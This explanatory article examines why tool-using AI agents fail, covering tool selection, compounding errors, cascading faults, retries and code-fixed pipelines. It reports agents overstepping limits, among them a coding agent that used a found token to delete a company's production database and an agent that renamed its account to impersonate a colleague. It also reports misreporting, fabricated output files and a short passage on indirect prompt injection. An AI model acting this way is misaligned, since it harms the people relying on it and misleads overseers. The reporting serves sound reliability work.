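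These results give developers a reason to filter the catalogue before the model sees it, though they don't establish a safe number of tools.

### Similar tools and errors that occur together

If close competitors cause most of the trouble, similar distractors should do more harm than unrelated ones. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by turning worked solutions to maths problems into about 12,000 small tools. They first gave a model only the tools a problem needed, then added distractors at five levels of similarity. At each level, they counted how many of the problems solved without distractors the model still solved.

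Qwen2.5-7B kept 94% of its correct answers with distractors from unrelated areas of maths, and 87% with the most similar ones. GPT-4o-mini kept about 90% in both cases. Llama 3 8B kept more with the most similar distractors (73%) than with unrelated ones (66%). The effect of similarity differed between models, at least among these small, older ones. Some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs.

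Choi and colleagues report that similar distractors do the most harm on problems that need many steps. The detailed results for GPT-4o-mini support this only weakly. Its accuracy on five-step problems averaged 70% with the least similar distractors and 67% with the most similar. Its average on seven-step problems was higher with the most similar distractors. The clearest gap is on problems with eight or more steps, but every score there is a multiple of one seventh, so the gap seems to come from only seven problems.

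Newer models hardly lost any accuracy. GPT-5 solved 99.2% of the problems with or without five distractors, and Claude 4.6 went from 98.4% to 97.8%. But GPT-5 called a tool on only about 5% of the problems with distractors, so its score shows very little about how well it chooses between similar tools. The refund agent can't avoid that choice, because it can't pay a customer without calling a tool.

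The researchers also labelled every kind of error they found in each failed run, such as choosing the wrong tool, writing wrong arguments, misusing a result, repeating a call and stopping before the task was done. When the catalogue contained distractors or lacked the right tools, wrong tool choices occurred together with a wider range of other errors. A wrong choice might cause the other mistakes, or a poor plan might cause all of them. Choi and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A developer who finds a wrong tool choice in a failed run should look for other errors as well, because correcting the choice alone may not make the run succeed.

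### Who can steer the choice

Since the model chooses partly by a tool's metadata, whoever writes the metadata can influence the choice, even without bad intent. A company that documents its parameters clearly may get more calls than a competitor whose tool works just as well. Li and colleagues cite work by Faghih and colleagues (2025) in which edits to a tool's description increased its use more than tenfold. They also cite several studies of deliberate manipulation through names, descriptions and other tool documents.

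MCP makes this a question of trust, because the agent's program fetches each tool's metadata from the server that offers it. If the shop connects to an outside server, that server's operator writes text that enters the model's context alongside the shop's own instructions. The operator can later change that text without touching the shop's code. The probability of every tool name depends on the whole context, so the operator's description of one tool can also affect whether the model calls another, including tools the operator doesn't provide.

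Text in a tool's result can have the same effect. When the refund agent calls `find_order`, the result may include a note the customer typed at checkout. The shop needs the note as information about the order, but the model receives it as more text in the same context. If part of the note reads like an instruction, it can make the model more likely to call `issue_refund`, even though nobody at the shop wrote it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can come from any source that outsiders can write to, including web pages, emails and shared documents.

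A developer can sort the shop's tool catalogue, describe every parameter and test each tool in several positions, but this risk remains because the agent still reads whatever the customer wrote in the note. To keep hostile text there from changing which tools run, the program has to fix the sequence of calls before the model reads the note.

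## How small error rates multiply over a sequence of calls

Random sampling, a misleading parameter name or a long list of tools may cause errors in only a small share of an agent's calls. But most runs contain several calls, and one wrong call can make the whole run wrong. The chance of a fully correct run therefore falls as the run gets longer, an effect known as compounding.

### The product rule

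To complete a refund without a wrong choice, the agent has to pick the right tool at the first call, then again at the second, and so on to the end. If every step must succeed, the probability of a clean run is

P(clean run) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step is right, given that all the earlier ones were. If that chance is the same at every step, the formula shortens to pⁿ. Suppose the refund agent picks the right tool 98% of the time at each of its five calls. Then 0.98⁵ is 0.904, so about 961 runs in 10,000 contain at least one wrong choice.

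The short formula holds only if the agent never recovers from an error and its error rate stays the same throughout the run and for every request.

| Correct at each step | Clean runs, 5 steps | Clean runs, 20 steps | Clean runs, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

A developer who wants a given success rate s over n steps needs an accuracy of s^(1/n) at each one. For 90% over 20 steps, that is 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the number of steps:

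n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the success rate s for the whole task must be at least 50%, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.5% of the time can manage 138. The half-point difference, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, here doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

Real steps are rarely equally reliable. In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) give each component, whether a model or ordinary code, its own reliability and multiply them. Suppose the refund agent correctly chooses to call `check_policy` only 90% of the time but makes each of its other four choices correctly 99.5% of the time. About 1,179 runs in 10,000 go wrong. If the program always makes the policy check itself, about 199 do. Fixing one choice in code can therefore give most of the benefit of fixing them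 all, provided the developer knows which one is weak.

Errors may also cluster in certain requests. Suppose the agent never errs on 90% of requests but errs at 20% of steps on the rest, perhaps because those customers have several open orders. The average error rate is still 2% per step, but 672 in 10,000 five-step runs contain an error, compared with 961 when errors are spread evenly. Over 20 steps, 90% of runs have no errors, compared with 67% when errors are spread evenly.

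In this example, the error rate also appears to fall as a run goes on. It is 2% at the first step, but among runs that are still clean at the fifth it is only 0.9%, because many of the difficult requests have already failed. No individual run has become any safer.

### Catching and correcting errors

If the agent catches and corrects 80% of its wrong choices before a later step relies on them, the effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. Since 0.996⁵ is 0.980, faulty runs fall from 961 to about 198 in 10,000. This estimate leaves out false alarms and corrections that are themselves wrong. It also applies only to errors the agent can still undo, which excludes an email already sent.

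There is reason to doubt that agents reach 80% on their own, because noticing a problem doesn't always change what they do next. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, using 97 tasks from industrial statistics. At certain points the agent had to run a diagnostic, such as checking whether a measuring gauge was accurate enough, and continue only if the result allowed it. The researchers varied the data so that the same point in a task sometimes called for continuing and sometimes for stopping or changing course.

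The agents chose correctly in 92% of the matched cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases, they reported the correct diagnostic value and then ran the analysis it ruled out. Telling the agents they were allowed to stop raised one model's accuracy in the stop-or-change cases from 23% to 79%, but the other twelve models stayed below 50%. The scoring is strict, since it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses the result. Experts who reviewed a sample of the final reports judged that 47% relied on invalid evidence, with an interval of 31% to 61%.

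Better models may not fix this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting. If the hypothesis is right, a stronger agent could make fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them, so a developer would have to measure both the error rate and the share caught.

The program that runs an agent can help it recover from errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its working environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This improved task success compared with the other methods tested. The agent can only undo what the program can restore, which for the shop might include a draft email but not a completed payment. A rule in code can also catch some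 errors before the call runs.

### Asking several times and voting

Another approach is to ask for the same decision several times and take the majority. If each of three independent votes is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each call has a 2% error rate and errors are independent, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to about 0.12%. The vote has to be on proposed calls, since running `issue_refund` three times would pay the customer three times.

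Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) build a system on this idea in *The Six Sigma Agent*. It breaks a task into small steps, has several cheap models attempt each one, groups their answers by meaning, and then counts the votes. If the vote is close, it asks for more answers, up to thirteen. The researchers, who work for the software company Lyzr, report that this cut errors from 5% per step to 3.4 per million.

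That figure depends heavily on the models making different mistakes. Patel and colleagues give a formula for the case in which they don't:

P(majority wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P(majority wrong if independent) + ρ × p

Here ρ measures how strongly errors occur together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula describes a simple case where the voters are either all right or all wrong together, or err independently. The paper puts ρ at about 0.4 for repeated answers from one model and 0.08 for models from different families. With these values, the refund agent loses much of the gain from voting.

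| Method | Error per call | Faulty runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, no correction | 2% | 961 |
| 80% of errors caught and corrected | 0.4% | 198 |
| Three votes, independent errors | 0.12% | 59 |
| Three votes, different model families (ρ = 0.08) | 0.27% | 134 |
| Three votes, one model (ρ = 0.4) | 0.87% | 428 |

The same formula doesn't support the paper's main claim. With a 5% error rate and a correlation (ρ) of 0.08, shared errors alone contribute 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, however many models vote. Patel and colleagues say their design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving their formula for thirteen voters and 3.4 errors per million gives a limit of about 0.00005. They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the models share.

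In a test on one model, Gemma3 12B, Sinha and colleagues also found that voting helped only marginally, and far less than having the model write out its reasoning. At each step, they took a vote over enough samples to use as many tokens as the written reasoning would have.

Voting can even make a wrong choice more likely. In the earlier example, the model should have checked the policy first, but it chose `issue_refund` 88% of the time. A majority vote of three would make that mistake 96% of the time.

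Yang and Zhu give a more favourable formula for cases where one right answer is enough. If two independent attempts each succeed 98% of the time, at least one will be right 99.96% of the time. This only helps if the program can recognise the right answer. It can for `find_order` if the order has to match the customer's email address, but recognising the right reading of an ambiguous complaint is much harder.

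### Errors that lead to more errors

The short product formula also requires a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether the rate stays constant. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the task required no planning.

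Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns, so the model's accuracy must have fallen during the run.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer, or because the model's own mistakes stayed in the context and affected what it wrote next. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, which points to context length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such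 as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training on task success makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its context, or that removing old reasoning from the context lets it handle each turn afresh. Many current agents use reasoning models, so this result makes self-conditioning less of a concern for them, although the test covered only one model family on one artificial task.

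The effect may also be hard to recognise in real work, because an agent that keeps searching the wrong page may be copying its own mistakes or may just have a bad plan. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. These figures are rough because they rely on the researchers' own judgement of written failure descriptions.

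For models that did show the effect, removing old turns from the context helped a good deal. That works for a running total, because the model needs only the latest value, but a refund agent may lose the record of a refund it has already paid. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped Gemma models early on but used up their context sooner. It hardly improved Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

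A later experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), found that a model did not lose count over a long run when it wrote the counter out and nothing else was injected into the context. The paper contrasts this with other work, in which a model that did not write down the round number lost track of it during 196 dependent tool calls. The author draws no conclusion from the stable counter alone, because a model can extend a written sequence just by continuing the pattern. Still, a developer can avoid the problem by having code keep the count.

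### Half-lives and time horizons

For longer work, it is hard to say what counts as one step. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work, much as radioactive atoms decay. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and

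P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / 50% horizon)

An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Under the same formula, the agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to what a constant failure rate predicts, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest recorded at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a ratio of 0.09, whereas a constant failure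 rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. These estimates are uncertain because the set contained few long tasks. METR (2026) has since enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his assumption that agents fail at a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the fitted failure rate fell with task length for every model. This would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) that differ by a factor of twenty.

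But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose 70% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and 30% are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. On tasks of 26 minutes, the agent completes 97% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 51 minutes, it completes 71% of the easy ones and nearly none of the hard ones, or 50% overall. These made-up figures almost reproduce the results for Opus 4.5, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant.

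Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the type of curve that METR fits. So can a mixture in which the failure rate rises during every task. The curve therefore can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

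Running each task twice helps test whether the failure rate within a task is constant. If it is, a model should succeed on both of two independent runs as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. In METR's data, however, the leading models succeeded on both runs about as often as they succeeded once on tasks only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

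This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. Zhao cautions that the difficulty of tasks may instead grow faster than the time people need for them. The result also depends on untested assumptions, and it disappears for the leading models in the newer set when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. But no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate, so a developer has no good reason to assume that an agent is less likely to fail on its fifth call because the first four were correct.

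### Success on every attempt

A standard measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds on at least one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the refund agent with 90.4% clean runs, pass^3 is 74% and pass@3 is 99.9%. Pass@3 is relevant if someone can look at three drafts and choose the best, but not if a shop acts on every run, because a correct refund for one customer doesn't repair a wrong one for another.

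*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result for GPT-4o on simulated retail service, in which the agent completed 61% of tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, the figure for all eight would have been about 2%, so the agent must have done some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

Newer models can show the same split. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on the 48 tasks for which continuing to the end was correct, which means it completed 15 tasks in all three attempts, 11 in one or two, and 22 in none. On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, ten of the 13 models never took the right route at the first attempt, so their pass^3 there must be zero. These failures were consistent, so more attempts would not have helped much.

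An average pass^k can hide changes in individual tasks. If a new prompt makes the agent more reliable on tasks about broken kettles and less reliable on tasks about late deliveries, the average may stay the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs of each task before and after a change.

The number of customers the shop serves badly depends on the success rate of single runs, not on pass^k. But pass^k helps show where the failures are. If pass^k is close to pᵏ, the failures are spread across all kinds of request, and the shop needs a lower error rate or better checks throughout. If pass^k is much higher, the failures are concentrated in a few kinds, such as requests from customers with several open orders, and the shop can send those cases to a person or handle them in code.

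## How one wrong call spreads through later steps

A cascade needs only one error, because later steps rely on its result, whereas compounding happens because each extra step adds a new chance of error. The later steps in a cascade may work as intended and still do harm because they started from false information.

Suppose the refund agent reads the message about the kettle in order 4417 but asks `find_order` for order 4471. That order exists. It is another customer's £95 coffee machine, delivered six days ago. The rest of the run could go like this:

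| Call | What happens | Evidence that could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | Returns order 4471 | The order number, item, name and email address all differ from those in the customer's message |
| `check_policy` | Correctly finds that the shop accepts returns of a coffee machine after six days | The customer asked about a kettle |
| `issue_refund` | Pays £95 to the card used for order 4471 | The receipt gives a stranger's name and the wrong amount |
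| `send_email` | Tells the kettle's owner that her refund is on its way | She receives no money, and may write back |
| `close_ticket` | Marks the case as finished | Order 4417 still has no refund recorded against it |

The agent called the right five tools in the right order, and its only original mistake was one wrong argument. Before the third call, the shop can fix the mistake for free by looking up the right order. After that call, the shop has to recover £95 from a stranger and still owes its customer £40.

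Nothing in this run produces an error message. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents work well in software engineering partly because programs can check the output and mistakes surface quickly. A refund to the wrong person may go unnoticed until someone complains.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

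In the refund example, the agent had evidence of its mistake from the first result onward. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The runs came from two public collections, and most were attempts to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code.

For each run, an annotator read the full record and identified the earliest fault that led to the final failure. It then traced each point where the agents reused the faulty information, up to the symptom, which was either a wrong final answer or the point where the run ended without an answer. It also recorded whether anything in the run contradicted the error before the symptom, and what the agents did with that evidence.

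The median error chain had five recorded hops from the original error to its symptom. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the annotated runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Often one agent reached a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it.

Contradicting evidence appeared before the symptom in 68 of the 95 runs (72%). In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

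Noticing a problem rarely solved it either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agent usually responded by retrying or making a new plan. This often changed the next action but not the false belief behind it. No response fully removed the faulty information. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

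These figures need some caution because the annotator was a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no agreement rate with human annotators. They did compare Claude's results with human labels that came with the larger collection, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. Some disagreement is expected because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may not be the step where the error began.

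The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice contradicting evidence and recover. An annotator who knows that a run failed may find the evidence more obvious than it was. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about payments or deletions.

The researchers describe one cascade with effects outside the agent, in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

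### How handoffs hide an error

The refund agent keeps the customer's message and the wrong order in the same context, so it can still compare them at the last step. In systems with several agents, an agent often passes on only its conclusion, so the next one may not have the evidence to check it.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied how errors spread through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text. In the paper's illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rise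 to supply chain disruption. The reviewer has no filing to check the figure against and approves the report.

To measure the effect, the researchers changed 346 figures in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, judging without the correct answers, flagged 72.0% of the errors in that output but only 50.9% in the final report.

They then modelled an error as moving through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative, and finally invisible. At each of the three handoffs, a program compared the numbers with reference values, and the next agent received a correction for any mismatch. If the share of errors that escape each check is s, the model predicts that

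P(error survives) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and changes of number format, but their results also suggest that the checks tended to miss the same errors. The first check caught about 261 of the 346 errors. Multiplying the escape rates implies that the next two checks should have caught about 48 of the remaining 85, but they caught five.

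The 89.3% escape rate at the last handoff also overstates how hard errors are to detect. Earlier checks had already removed many of them, so there were fewer left to find. In a separate test without corrections along the way, a similar program detected 67.1% of the errors in the final report.

Checking only at the end barely helped, leaving 58.4% of errors in the report compared with 60.7% with no check. The final check couldn't correct the errors it found, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it does support checking while a later step can still use the correction. Even then, the next agent dropped the wrong number without putting in the right one in about a third of the cases that the checks caught.

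An error can spread faster when several agents repeat it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used multi-agent frameworks. They gave one agent an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the false claim, even in some set-ups that had a reviewer.

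They model each message that repeats the claim as a separate chance for the receiving agent to adopt it. If each message succeeds with probability β and k agents repeat the claim, then

P(adopts the claim) = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for a network in which agents broadcast to one another. At that value, an agent would adopt the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one other agent and 75% of the time after hearing it from three. Yet three messages provide no more evidence than one, because they all come from the same notice.

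How far the error spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph, a false claim given to the supervising agent reached every agent, but one given to a worker reached only 9.7% of them. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The refund agent has a similar weak point in `find_order`, since all the later calls depend on its result.

An ordinary mistake is probably less dangerous than the complete spread in five frameworks suggests, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative. In separate tests, they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and it corrupted the final result in 0% to 3.3% of LangChain runs and 5% to 46.7% of MetaGPT runs, depending on the type of task.

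They also argue that late corrections take more effort, because contaminated work rose from 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step two to 3.9 when it came at step six. That measure counts what the agents produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections took no more effort than early ones.

### Failures that read like normal output

A cascade can also begin when a tool or program fails, even if the model chose correctly. If the error text enters the context as ordinary data, the model may write something plausible about it.

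Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes such a case in a personal assistant that he runs. Every night, one model call extracted themes from about 290 notes and another combined them into a digest. A malformed character caused the server to reject one request with an HTTP 400 error. A logging function wrote the error to the same output channel as the extracted themes, so the program saved it as a theme. The second call then produced an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it to Wu as a routine digest. The notes mentioned no such crisis. The most important fix was a single operator that sent error messages to a separate channel.

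This was one of 22 silent failures, four involving fabricated content, that Wu documented over about eight weeks. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output found roughly 70% of them, while the system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none.

The comparison is partly circular, because Wu counted only failures that automated checks had missed. The study also covers only one system, and he classified the incidents with the AI assistant that had helped him build that system, without independent reviewers. The study documents how such failures happen, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere.

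In some of the other failures, the cause was hard to see. In one, a model provider's free quota ran out, and the full error message included this reason. Three programs in turn passed the error along and removed detail, until the alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". In another, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The diagnostic tools lacked permission to inspect the drive and returned nothing, which was recorded as normal.

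The shop could make the same mistake if `find_order` returned an empty list whenever its database timed out. The agent would tell the customer that she had no order, which is a reasonable conclusion from an empty list. The tool therefore has to return different results for "no matching order" and "the search failed".

### Where the program puts an error message

Even an accurate error message can lead to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the argument if the error named a bad one, and stop and tell the user if the service refused access.

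In the first experiment, the program left each error in the tool's result, as agent programs normally do. After a temporary failure, five of the six main models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error as a note in the user's message, those five models acted correctly almost every time.

But the same change made some models much worse at stopping. When a service refused access, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the error in its normal place, but in only 2% after the researchers removed the failed call and added the note with advice to stop. When they kept the failed call and put the identical note after it in a new user message, the model stopped every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B stopped in none of 60 cases even with the stronger instruction "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped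 in 59 with a new user message.

This placement helped on one public test of tool failures but had no measurable effect on another. On the first, it raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. The benefit may have been limited partly because the program had to recognise each type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors in the first test.

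The clearest example of a cascade came from a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service and write the results to a file. When the service refused access, the agent could only produce results by making them up. Without the note, it wrote a fabricated file in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the note, it reported the access problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The study covered only six tasks per model and none of the large commercial models, so a team would have to test the note's placement on its own agent.

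In these experiments, the advice after a temporary failure was "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The tools in the controlled experiments only read data, but Woo and colleagues warn that the same advice could make an agent repeat a payment.

### Retries that pay twice

Suppose `issue_refund` times out. The request may never have reached the payment service, the service may still be processing it, or the service may have paid the customer but its reply was lost. The agent receives the same timeout message in all three cases.

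Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work. The tasks told the agents to do everything exactly once, and a hidden record showed what the services had really done. These are the results for the strongest models:

| What happened | What the agent could find out | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
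| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | Where the service had a record, it showed the action | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress | The record showed nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | The call had reported success | 74% |

In the first case, models can avoid duplicates by checking the record before they retry. The strongest models did this, while weaker ones created duplicates in 18% of episodes.

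In the second case, checking can itself lead to the duplicate. The agent might look for the refund after 30 seconds, find nothing and call `issue_refund` again. If the original request goes through after 90 seconds, the customer receives £80 instead of £40. Retrying was reasonable on the evidence, since it would have been right if the first request had been lost.

Li proves that better checking alone can't solve this. Any method that eventually retries lost requests will also produce a duplicate if a request is delayed long enough, because a slow request can look exactly like a lost one until after the retry. Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few do. The third case is beyond the model's control because the network makes the extra copy.

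Retries in the surrounding program can make things worse. When Li had the program repeat failed calls automatically, without telling the model, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents rarely reported the damage. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent said the task was complete.

All these percentages describe what happened after Li deliberately caused a fault. They don't show how often an ordinary agent pays twice, which also depends on how often its services time out or deliver a request twice.

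Many payment services can recognise a repeated request if it carries the same unique key as the first. But Wang and colleagues point out that a model generates each retry from scratch, so the wording may change. If the shop's program calculates the key from the whole request, a change in the reason from "arrived broken" to "damaged in transit" produces a new key, and the service treats the retry as a second refund.

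### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

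Most of the public information about the incident comes from posts by the founder, Jer Crane. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was working on a routine task when its login details did not match. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the call.

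The model treated a guess as a fact. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation to Crane, which said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, and added, "I didn't verify." A model generates such an explanation afterwards, so it is not a record of what caused the choice, but this one is consistent with the reported events. The agent had also received written rules against destructive commands, but they did not stop the call.

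A wrong guess did so much damage because decisions people had made before the run began left safeguards out. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the token had broad permissions that reached beyond staging. Railway's interface let one call delete a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

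The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports. Such a delay makes a wrong deletion reversible, and backups stored elsewhere would have survived the deletion. If the token had worked only in staging, the same guess would have produced an error message and left the live database unchanged.

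## Fixing the sequence of tools in code

The refund agent looked up the wrong order, then made four more calls with the wrong record in its context. A developer can take the choice of tools away from the model by fixing their sequence in code. The model still reads and writes text at some steps.

| Who writes the sequence | When | How long it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Before any run | Until they change the code |
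| The model | At the start of each run | For that run |
| A program or a model, working from earlier runs | After enough successful runs | Until it fails or someone replaces it |

### A pipeline written by people

A fixed pipeline calls tools in an order that its developers chose. For the refund agent, it takes about a dozen lines:

```python
def handle(message, sender):
    request = read_message(message)        # MODEL interprets the message
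    if request.kind != "refund":
        return send_to_person(message)

    order = find_order(request.order_id)   # raises an error if the search fails
    if order is None or order.email != sender or order.refunded:
        return send_to_person(message)

    covered = check_policy(order, request.reason)
    if covered:
        issue_refund(order.id, order.price)

    text = write_email(order, covered)     # MODEL words the reply
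    send_email(order.email, text)
    close_ticket()
```

The model runs twice. It returns the type of request, the order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "arrived broken" or "changed mind", in `read_message`, and it words the reply in `write_email`. Code makes every other decision, mostly by checking the shop's records, and it always checks the policy before a payment, however the model interprets the message.

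Fixing the sequence in code prevents the wrong tool choices that spoiled 961 of 10,000 runs at a 2% error rate, but the model can still misread a message. If it writes order 4471 instead of 4417, the email addresses don't match and the case goes to a person. If it picks the wrong reason for 2% of messages, `check_policy` receives that wrong reason in 200 of 10,000 cases.

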